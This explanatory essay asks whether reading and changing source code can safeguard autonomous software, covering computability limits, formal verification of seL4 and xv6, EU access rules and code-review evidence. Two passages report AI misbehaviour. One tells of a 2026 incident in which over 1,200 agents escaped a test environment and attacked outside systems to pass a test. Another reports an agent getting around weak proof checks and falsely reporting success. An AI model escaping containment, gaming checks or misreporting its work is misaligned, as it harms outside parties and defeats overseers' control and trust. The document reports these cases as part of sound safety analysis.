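# Can people safeguard autonomous software by inspecting and altering its source code?

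## What it means to inspect and alter an autonomous system

Source code is the human-readable text of a computer program. Programmers write it in a language such as Python or C, and another program translates it into the instructions that the machine runs. When a program goes wrong, programmers read the code, find the line at fault, change it and run the program again. Autonomous systems are programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Because these systems are programs, people who worry about them are often told that the designers can always open the source code, see what the system is going to do and change it.

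The reassurance comes in two strengths. The strong version holds that access to source code is enough to keep a system safe. The weak version holds only that access helps. Hardly anybody disputes the weak version, and it is compatible with a great deal of harm, since a thing can help and still fail most of the time. Anyone who wants to rely on access in place of other safeguards needs the strong version, which requires four things to be true of the same system:

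1. The source code determines what the system does.
2. Somebody reads it.
3. The reader notices the problem.
4. A correction takes hold in time to prevent the harm.

As an illustration, if each of these four conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold together about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The real figures are unknown, and the conditions are surely not independent, because code that is hard to understand is usually hard to repair too. Still, the strong claim is false if even one condition fails often, while the weak claim only requires all four to hold together occasionally.

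### What there is to read

Inspection means reading a system's code or internals to find out what it will do. Alteration means people changing its code, settings or weights in order to change its behaviour. Both depend on what the system consists of, and source code is often only part of it.

A shop might use an agent, an autonomous system built on a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor, to handle refunds. Around the language model sits the harness, an ordinary program that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An engineer can read the harness line by line. But the machine runs a translation of that text, joined to libraries that other people wrote, and an engineer who has read only the shop's own files has read neither the translation nor the libraries. The largest refund the agent may grant is probably a number in a settings file, and somebody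 can change it from 50 to 5,000 without editing the source code. The language model itself consists of weights, the numbers in a neural network that training sets and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the file can look at every weight, though researchers dispute whether that makes the network a white box, a system whose workings are open to view. Logs record what the agent has done, in as much detail as a programmer chose to keep.

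Two driving examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (Vallor and Bekey, 2017) show the difference between code that states a behaviour and code that does not. The first is a hand-written rule: if the car is going to turn right, switch on the indicator 75 metres before the turn. A reader can find that rule, understand it and change the distance to 100 metres. The second is a neural network that takes in road conditions, light, speed, position and destination and outputs pedal pressure and steering commands. Layers of nodes joined by weighted connections link the inputs to the outputs, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to those of a well-driven car. The trained network may well slow down and move over for a cyclist, but it has no line of code about cyclists that a person could read or edit.

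Testing differs from inspection in that the tester runs the system and watches what it does. Each method catches things the other misses. If a payroll program contains a branch that runs only on 29 February, someone reading the source can find it on any day of the year, but a tester who never sets the clock to that date will miss it. In principle, the source covers every input, although logicians have established limits on what anyone can prove about a program from its text. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, but it exercises the translated program, the libraries, the settings and the weights together, whether or not anyone understands them. Even so, good past performance can mislead. Vallor and Bekey recall that IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. They call such unforeseen outputs rare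 and virtually impossible to eradicate.

### Systems that change themselves, and systems that meet

All this assumes that the system hasn't changed since somebody read it, but a self-optimising system changes its own settings, weights or code to score better on some measure. How much that matters to someone inspecting the system depends on which of these it changes.

The mildest way a system can change itself is by adjusting its own settings. A heating controller might start the boiler a little earlier or later each morning until the house is warm by seven. The source code stays the same, and anyone who reads it can find out how far the start time can move.

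A junk-mail filter built on a small neural network might adjust its weights each time its owner marks a message as junk. Its source code describes how it makes those adjustments, but reading the code can't reveal which messages it will block next month, because that depends on the mail that arrives and what the owner does with it.

The third grade is self-modification, in which a program rewrites its own source code. For example, the owner of a script that sorts family photographs might set it up to time itself, try to write a faster version of its own file, and keep whichever version runs faster. Someone who read the script in January cannot assume that it is the same in June. They can read it again if they know that it changed. They would also need to check what it now does, because the script would keep a version that ran faster by skipping every large photograph.

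Trouble can also come from hidden interactions, which are effects of several components acting together that no single component's code describes. For example, an electric heater that switches on below 21 degrees might share a room with an air conditioner that switches on above 20. Between those temperatures both machines run, working against each other and raising the electricity bill. Each controller's code is correct, and neither mentions the other device. A careful person who read both programs could predict the result, but only if they also knew that the machines shared a room, which is not in either program.

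### Does a machine do only what people put into it?

The safeguard rests on the belief that machines do only what people instruct them to do, which is older than modern programming languages. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". A century later, the physicist Douglas Hartree used her words in a dispute over the phrase "electronic brain". According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Hartree had written to the *Times* that the new machines could do only what their operators instructed them to do, and in 1949 he added Lovelace's remark to strengthen his case.

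In 1950 Alan Turing replied to Lady Lovelace's objection that computers cannot originate anything by saying that they surprised him all the time. *Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018) explains that they did so by filling the gaps in his incomplete calculations. This is a fairly weak reply to Lovelace, since people can be surprised by the consequences of their own instructions without the machine having originated anything. It is a much stronger argument against relying on the inspection and alteration of source code as a safeguard, because a programmer who has not worked out what the instructions lead to has no particular reason to look for the mistake. Later in the same paper, Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict what it does.

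In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) observed that people believed nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and inferred that a machine's operation is "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy". Wiener rejected both ideas, but his best argument is almost entirely against the second. He granted that people may in principle be able to eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they make. But they may understand it only long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism can no longer prevent anything.

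Wiener described an IBM checkers program that learned by going over the record of past games and adjusting the weight it gave to factors such as the value and mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that such machines escape their maker's completely effective control. That conclusion seems too quick, because a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch the program off before it does any harm. Wiener's example of a bottle factory is better. The owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months but did not know to. Wiener compared this predicament to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient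 cannot stand up because they get no signal about the position of their limbs.

Four months later Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied in the same journal. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", malfunctions aside. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's or, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. But a rule for deriving things can yield results that its author has never seen, as Samuel's own program did each time it settled on a new weighting. So Samuel can be right about where the behaviour comes from while Wiener is right about whether anyone will understand it in time, and the safeguard depends on the second question. A writer in *Creative Computing* (1977) criticised people who presume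 that a programmer who can write general prescriptions for adaptive behaviour can also comprehend their remote consequences, after millions of operations and after the mechanism has interacted with its environment.

Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on an earlier Wiener paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worry about automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. Two decades without catastrophe are some evidence for this view, but only about the computers of those decades. A few paragraphs earlier, Samuel himself remarked that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he could not foresee how fast machines would grow in speed and complexity. Samuel may have been overconfident in 1981 for the same reason.

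Versions of the older view persist. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". They are writing about moral status rather than safety, and they leave open that future systems may differ. Even if they are right, a rigid objective, like that of Wiener's bottle factory, doesn't determine the means a system uses to pursue it.

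### Who answers for an agent that changes itself

In *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether an agent that can alter its own program might become so independent that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They were responding to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents. Floridi and Sanders relied on "levels of abstraction", roughly the idea that what a thing counts as depends on which of its features an observer takes into account.

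Grodzinsky and colleagues accept the method and use two levels, the user's view and the designer's view. They imagine an agent controlled by a table, which one can picture as rows that each pair a situation with an action. The table may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. A user might take an agent with an unmodifiable table for something like a person, but the designer can see the table and tell that it is not one. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They then grant that an agent with a fully modifiable table could be capable of learning and intentionality in the technical senses that Floridi and Sanders require, but hold that its designer would still retain strong moral responsibility.

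This is a persuasive reason to blame the designer, who chose to release something that could rewrite its own table, but it does little to show that inspecting and altering the code is a safeguard. The argument about the unmodifiable table works because the designer can see the table that is running. Once the agent can rewrite every row, the designer knows only the starting table and the rule for changing it, and has to look again to know anything more. A designer can therefore be responsible for behaviour that he or she cannot predict. Vallor and Bekey similarly conclude that people remain morally accountable for the machines they design, yet keeping meaningful control of them is immensely hard, because supervisors cost money and are slower than the machine, and self-learning robots often work in ways that are opaque even to their programmers.

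The engineer John McDermid is more optimistic. In the University of York post *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), he maintains that human control is always possible but takes different forms depending on the system. People can override a system in operation only if they have the time, knowledge and skills. Their knowledge must come from a source other than the system, or they end up clicking "OK" on whatever it proposes. Where people cannot override the system, they exercise control when they decide whether to deploy it. Engineers must then establish beforehand that the system will shut itself off when necessary, as stock exchanges do when a share price leaves a set range, or that it can keep going until it reaches a state of minimum risk, which may take seconds for a car and days for a ship.

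The natural time to read source code is before deployment, when people don't have to keep up with a running system. But a self-optimising system changes after deployment, so people would be inspecting it before it takes its later form. McDermid touches on this difficulty when he notes that automatic off switches get more complex for systems that adapt in operation.

### Where current rules rely on access

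The European Union's AI Act builds parts of the safeguard into law by giving officials two routes to source code. One of them, Article 74, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring. Under the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, national market surveillance authorities get the source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have either exhausted tests and audits that use the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, authorities have few if any high-risk requirements to check a system's code against.

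Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which underlie most agents, and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. For these evaluations, the Commission may request access to the model by technical means "including source code". Providers that refuse face fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this access the most significant part of the evaluation power.

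The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets detailed rules under which officials' access may extend beyond source code to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is interacting. This access may be as broad as what the provider gives its own employees. Evidently the drafters did not expect the source code of such a model to be enough to show what it does. The power to modify is meant for evaluation, not for repairing a model already in use. In urgent cases, the regulation allows an interim order that can keep a model off the market.

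The nearest equivalent in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its practical approaches to safety include "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems". Another article in the National Law Review argues that such intervention works only if the overseers understand the system, testing reveals how it will behave once deployed, and a person is placed where intervening can still make a difference. It predicts that this last safeguard will weaken as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

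The article's main example is a 2026 incident in which more than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems in order to pass a test. The developer was running its own agents on its own premises but did not detect the attack. One of the targets, another AI company, began tracking it first.

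## What can be proved about a program from its source code

The following Python program starts with a positive whole number n. While n is not 1, the program halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1.

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

If n starts at 7, it becomes 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the program stops after 16 steps. Starting from 8, it takes three. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every starting number, but nobody has proved it. Barina (2025), in *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture*, quotes the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who called the problem "completely out of reach of present-day mathematics".

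Barina's project checked every number below 2^71 and found no exception to the Collatz conjecture, using 12,395 years of processor time and 159 years of graphics chip time. The project page, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, dated November 2026, gives a slightly higher limit of 2075 × 2^60, or about 2.4 thousand billion billion. The first number above that limit could still climb forever or fall into a loop that misses 1. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents and mathematicians share proofs, lists a September 2026 manuscript claiming that at least some fixed fraction of all numbers reach 1 fairly quickly. That claim is still under review, and the full conjecture is still open.

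So a person can understand each of these five lines perfectly and still not know whether the program always stops. The source code determines what happens to every number, as the safeguard requires, but a reader may not be able to work it out.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Someone may eventually settle whether the Collatz program always stops. The halting problem is the more general problem of finding a procedure that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always reports correctly whether the program will stop on that input, and no such procedure exists.

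To see why, suppose somebody had written the procedure and called it HALTS. A programmer could then write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program and uses HALTS to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. CONTRARY runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When CONTRARY is run on its own text, it therefore runs forever if HALTS reports that it stops, and stops if HALTS reports that it runs forever. HALTS is wrong either way, so nobody can write a version that is always right.

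In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this result from stopping to behaviour in general. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states Rice's theorem as "any non-trivial property concerning the behaviour of programs is undecidable". A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no procedure gives the correct yes or no for every program. Behaviour means what a program does with each input, regardless of how it is written. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether all it does is add 1 to the number it receives. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

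The proof shows that anyone with a perfect checker of behaviour could solve the halting problem. Suppose a company sells a checker that reports, for any program at all, whether it will ever e-mail a customer's card number to a stranger. Somebody who wants to know whether a program P stops on an input x writes a new program with two steps:

1. Run P on x in a simulation that nothing can leave.
2. Once P has stopped, e-mail a card number to a stranger.

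The new program leaks the card number if P stops, and leaks nothing if P runs forever, because it never reaches step 2. If the checker were always right, the company could therefore use it to determine whether any program P stops on any input x. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the company cannot have such a checker.

The same trick works for other properties. The programmer asks whether a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property, and then makes step 2 do something for which the answer is the opposite.

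### What the theorem rules out

Rice's theorem rules out a method that covers every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but a method can have any two of these properties. For example, a checker might approve only programs that contain no instructions for using a network. It would never approve a program that e-mails card numbers to strangers, but it would also reject every harmless e-mail program. Many useful tools also reject some harmless programs, or sometimes answer "don't know".

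*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to automated code review and to the verification of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems, and concludes that neither can ever give total guarantees. It suggests that students ask which commercial claims would require somebody to decide a behavioural property of arbitrary programs. This is a good question, but a vendor who claims to have verified its own product is making a claim about one program, and Rice's theorem does not rule that claim out. The claim may still be false or unsupported.

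People can often prove what a particular program does, and they can also prove things about whole classes of programs. For example, a program always stops if it never calls itself and every loop repeats a number of times fixed before the loop begins. Rice's theorem doesn't imply that even the Collatz conjecture is unprovable, because the conjecture concerns a single program. Someone may yet prove it.

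Real computers have finite memory, so a program that receives no further input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, somebody could find out which by watching for the repetition, but this is hopeless for all but tiny systems, because even 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states.

### Can people contain a program they cannot predict?

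*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies computability theory to a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, can execute, and that its input might be as complex as the state of the world. They argue that strict containment requires people to simulate the superintelligence, which is infeasible in theory and in practice. The card-number example shows why it is infeasible in theory. An agent that can run any program can run P on x and then do harm, so anybody who could always predict whether it will do harm could solve the halting problem.

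One reply is that designers don't have to contain an arbitrary program, because they can build one from a class that they know how to check. Melo and colleagues gave a version of this reply in 2025, proposing that designers restrict advanced systems to finite configurations that always halt, which people could in principle check exhaustively.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers that this restriction only helps with one fixed system at one moment. If the system modifies itself, the guarantee has to hold for whichever configuration comes next. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 rules out a guarantee for all finite configurations, because no procedure can list every statement that is true of all finite structures. Checking even one fixed configuration can take impractically long. Gumbau Mezquita then treats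 self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine for every system whether safety survives the change. He argues that a second AI can't solve this by supervising the first, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general system is itself a general system that needs auditing.

These results are again about all systems at once, but a designer needs only a method that never approves an unsafe successor, even if it also rejects many safe ones. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, similarly rejects any rewrite it cannot prove is an improvement. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions are possible but counts them as sacrifices, because they limit what the system can become, slow down its verification or weaken the guarantee.

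That seems right, and it shifts the disagreement from mathematics to economics, since a company has to be willing to give up some capability for a system it can check. Many companies now build agents that write and run programs, which is close to the generality that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed.

The other weak point in the containment argument is the step from containing a program to predicting what it will do. People can sometimes prove that a container will hold any program they put in it, and the best example is the operating-system kernel seL4.

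### How a team proved a kernel correct

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel whose designers left out everything that could run as an ordinary program. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions. The seL4 team applied formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

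The team's paper, *seL4*, which first appeared in 2009, explains what this adds to testing with a fragment of C that divides one whole number by another:

```
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, run every part of this code without an error. But the program divides by zero if x is 0 and y is −1, or if x is −1 and y is 0. Any tester would think of those cases in a fragment this short, but nobody can be sure of thinking of every such case in a large program, while a proof has to cover every input.

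The most abstract specification describes what the kernel should do, but not how. The scheduler, for example, decides which waiting thread (a strand of a running program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. A second, more detailed specification defines how it chooses, using priorities and taking turns. The C code has to carry out this procedure efficiently.

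To prove anything about the C code, the team needed a mathematical model of what C code does. They built one in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The model represents memory, for example, as a function from addresses to bytes. The team also avoided some features of C that are awkward to reason about, such as goto statements, which jump to another place in the code.

The proof shows that the C program refines the specification. If the two start in matching states, then for each step the program can take, the specification allows a corresponding step after which their states match again. The program therefore never does anything the specification forbids, however long it runs. The team proved this in two stages, from the abstract specification to the detailed one and from there to the C code.

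Finally, the 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (the program that translates the C code), the assembly code, the hardware and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel were all correct. The team verified the remaining C code, about 7,500 lines.

The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about 30 person-months. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the whole project took about 25 person-years.

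When the seL4 team compared the C code with the detailed specification, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use and automated analysis. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. According to the seL4 website, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since the team completed the proof in 2009. The project is reporting on its own product, but it also reports small defects in every class of code it had left unverified, which makes the record more believable.

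The proof also matters for containment because it covers every possible behaviour of the programs that run on the kernel, including malicious ones. The team didn't need to predict what those programs would do to prove that they cannot crash the kernel. Later proofs show that, if engineers set the system up correctly, a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission. The kernel can therefore place strict limits on an arbitrary program, which the argument from Turing machines might seem to rule out.

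Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, prove that an unverified program running in a sandbox (a restricted environment) on xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, cannot change any files except through access it inherits when it starts. This guarantee covers only what the kernel controls. The program can still print anything on the screen, so if it is a persuasive agent, the proof offers no protection against what a person reading the screen then does.

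Verification also adds work to each alteration, and the amount depends on the change. The seL4 team took a day to add an operation that combined several existing ones, and less than a person-week to adjust the proof. Another change involved less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it invalidated facts about the kernel that the rest of the proof relied on. Anyone who wants a proof for a system that keeps changing itself has to do this kind of work for each version.

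### What a correct proof can miss

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what people want. The seL4 website warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For example, the seL4 kernel's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which one program might learn about another from how long an operation takes. The main theorem about xv6 covers what the system may print when a user types a command such as "echo hello world", but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore point out that people can run xv6 and see that it does produce output.

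The specification gap is likely to be far wider for an autonomous system than for a kernel. An engineer could write down "never refund more than 50 without approval" and might well prove that the harness around a shop's refund agent obeys it, but nobody knows how to express "never refund a customer who is lying" in a form that a proof could use. Even a flawless proof that Wiener's bottle factory made bottles as fast as possible would not have shown that this was the right goal.

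The other gap is the environment, meaning everything outside the program that affects what happens, such as weather and cyclists for a self-driving car. A proof concerns a model of the hardware, and real hardware can be faulty. The model can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard formal description of the RISC-V processor that their proof relied on. The environment also includes other programs, so a proof about one component can miss weak emergence, which is behaviour of a whole system that people can find only by running it.

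The source code that people read may also not match the program that runs. The remedy is reproducible builds, which let independent people confirm that the program was built from that source code.

The seL4 developers have since narrowed one of these gaps. They now check the compiled program against the C code, so for the configurations this check covers, they no longer have to trust the compiler. But some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to test those by other means.

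### How far AI has cut the cost

Until recently, the labor a proof required was a good reason not to formally verify most software. The seL4 team estimated that verifying another kernel by the same methods would take about 6 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to write the proofs for xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and finished in 102 days, including the time spent building their framework. If both worked every day, that is a little over half a person-year, or around a tenth of the seL4 team's estimate. They found 11 bugs in xv6 in the process.

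The comparison is rough. The xv6 proof covers several things that the original seL4 proof assumed or avoided, such as start-up code and multiple processors running at once, but it doesn't show that programs keep making progress or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. Both authors are also experts, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar saving. Agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption and secure messaging, and the cost of human supervision was roughly 20 to 40 times lower than for comparable verification by hand. For most of this software, though, the proofs show only that it runs without certain kinds of error. Only selected parts are also proved to compute the right result.

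*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) is less encouraging. It estimates that using AI to prove the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in seL4 would cost about $0.9 million to $1.8 million in fees to model providers. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the 11 person-years spent on the proof specific to seL4 would have cost $2.2 million, so the saving would be modest. But the estimate multiplies the number of goals by $12.60, the average cost per problem that another system reported on benchmarks, and goals in a real kernel may cost less to prove. The paper also proposes a way to lower such fees, which is some reason to emphasise how high they are.

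Specialised systems may not be necessary either. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent, given whole lemmas (the intermediate results that make up a proof), did better than purpose-built tools. The system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from the seL4 kernel. A kernel with that share of its theorems proved could still have a fatal bug that the unproved theorems would have ruled out.

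A computer checks each proof, so people don't have to read the 1.6 million lines that the agents wrote for xv6, but they do have to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one they wanted. In Philipp's project, the prover missed some defects that were found only through tests, attempts to communicate with other software, and human review of the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success.

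## How much people find when they read code, and how much gets read

Very few programs have a proof like seL4's. For the rest, someone has to read the source code and notice what is wrong with it. This is easiest when the code is ordinary and doesn't change. For fifty years, researchers have measured how well people find faults in such code.

### Fagan's inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal way of reading programs that IBM had applied to its operating systems. Four people take part: the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, its tester, and a moderator who runs the meeting and usually comes from an unrelated project. They begin inspecting the code when it first compiles without errors, before anyone tests it.

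1. Each person studies the program and its design documents alone, along with a list of the kinds of error that recent inspections have found.
2. The team meets, and one member explains the program to the others, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions until somebody recognises an error. The moderator writes it down and the team moves on without discussing how to fix it.
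3. The programmer fixes everything on the list.
4. The moderator checks the repairs. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Inspecting code is slow. For systems software, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour when inspectors study the code alone and 150 when they meet. He limits meetings to two hours because most teams find fewer errors after that. At these rates, four people spend a total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines, and the programmer needs about 16 more to fix the errors.

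Fagan's best result comes from a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote in 1975 for the insurer Aetna. Three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. Testing found another 8 per 1,000, or about 36 errors that had got past two careful inspections. Six months of use turned up no more, so the inspectors had found 82% of the known errors. Their share of all the errors may have been lower, since some may never have come to light.

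Fagan warned that his figures for operating systems did not represent every situation, and one insurance program is surely no more representative. But his procedure shows what reading needs to work well. The readers had the design documents, so they knew what the code was supposed to do, and somebody had set aside time for them to read it.

### What reviewers find now

Code review has since become less formal. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and one or more colleagues read it on screen and leave comments. If they approve, the programmer merges it into the shared code. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied this process at Microsoft by observing and interviewing developers, surveying them and their managers, and sorting hundreds of review comments by hand. Developers mainly wanted reviews to find defects,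 but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviewers also reported that their main difficulty was understanding the change, a finding that Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), all Microsoft employees, argued in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that reviews often miss functional problems that should block a change. They reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. Greiler later told *Communications of the ACM* that only a very small percentage of the comments they studied had anything to do with bugs.

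The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that the 15% figure doesn't measure how many defects reviewers detect. If a reviewer leaves 20 comments and three are about defects, the share is 15% whether the code contained three defects or thirty. The reviewer could lower it to 10% by adding ten comments about variable names, without missing any more defects. The figure shows that most review comments are about something other than defects, which is not enough to support the title of the Microsoft paper.

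In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They found that 75% had no effect on what the software visibly did, so anyone who relies on review to catch dangerous behaviour is relying on the other 25%. Fixing the 75% made the code easier to understand and change, which also helps safety, because people who need to correct a program in a hurry will do better if it is easy to follow.

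To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know how many defects there were to find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, estimated this using data from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers review their own work and record the defects they find at each stage. Their two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Developers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of its defects, and developers who reviewed their designs at that speed found nearly two thirds. The result held after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in the developers' ability. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method, gives a lower figure for designs, with developers catching 53% of their design defects in design reviews.

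These developers were reading their own programs, most of which were probably short. They knew what the code was for, which Microsoft's reviewers found hardest to work out, but they were also likely to repeat their own misunderstandings. A stranger reading a large autonomous system would be less likely to share those misunderstandings, but would have to work out what the code was for. It's not obvious who would do better, but there is little reason to expect the stranger to find nearly everything.

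An hour's reading that finds half of the defects is worthwhile for improving software, but it gives little assurance that a system will not do something terrible. Suppose a program has ten serious defects and a reader has a 55% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.55¹⁰, or about one in 400. If a second reader is equally good and misses defects independently of the first, together they notice each defect about 80% of the time and find all ten about one time in ten. In practice the second reader helps less than this, because a defect that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for another.

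### How fast a careful reader can go

Reviewers find fewer defects when they read too fast, but estimates of the limit differ. Kemerer and Paulk support a limit of 200 lines an hour. An article on CMCrossroads, which draws on a book by a company that sells review software, allows 400 to 500. It also recommends reading no more than 400 lines at once and stopping within an hour. It concludes that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The Aetna team read 539 statements an hour and still did well, but its code was a business program, which Fagan's teams could read several times faster than an operating system. So 200 lines an hour is a reasonable figure for code that matters, and a reader of simple code might go two or three times faster.

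At 200 lines an hour, one person could read all 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel in about 44 hours, or roughly a working week. Human inspection is most likely to work on small programs that rarely change.

Coding agents can produce more code than a colleague has time to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study of practitioners in which one participant reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. A colleague could once have read that person's weekly output carefully in an hour or two. Now it would take 50 to 100 hours at 200 lines an hour, or 20 to 40 hours at 500, leaving little time for other work. One participant's recollection is thin evidence for how common this is.

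### How much gets read

The best evidence on how a whole organisation responds to more code comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company let them analyse its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

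The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to about 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the median is a fair guide, reviewers who read everything would have read about three and a half times as many lines as before.

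The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

People also left comments in a smaller share of the reviews they still did. He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, from silent approvals. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems, but if people had kept reading each change as carefully as before, one would expect the comments to increase along with the changes.

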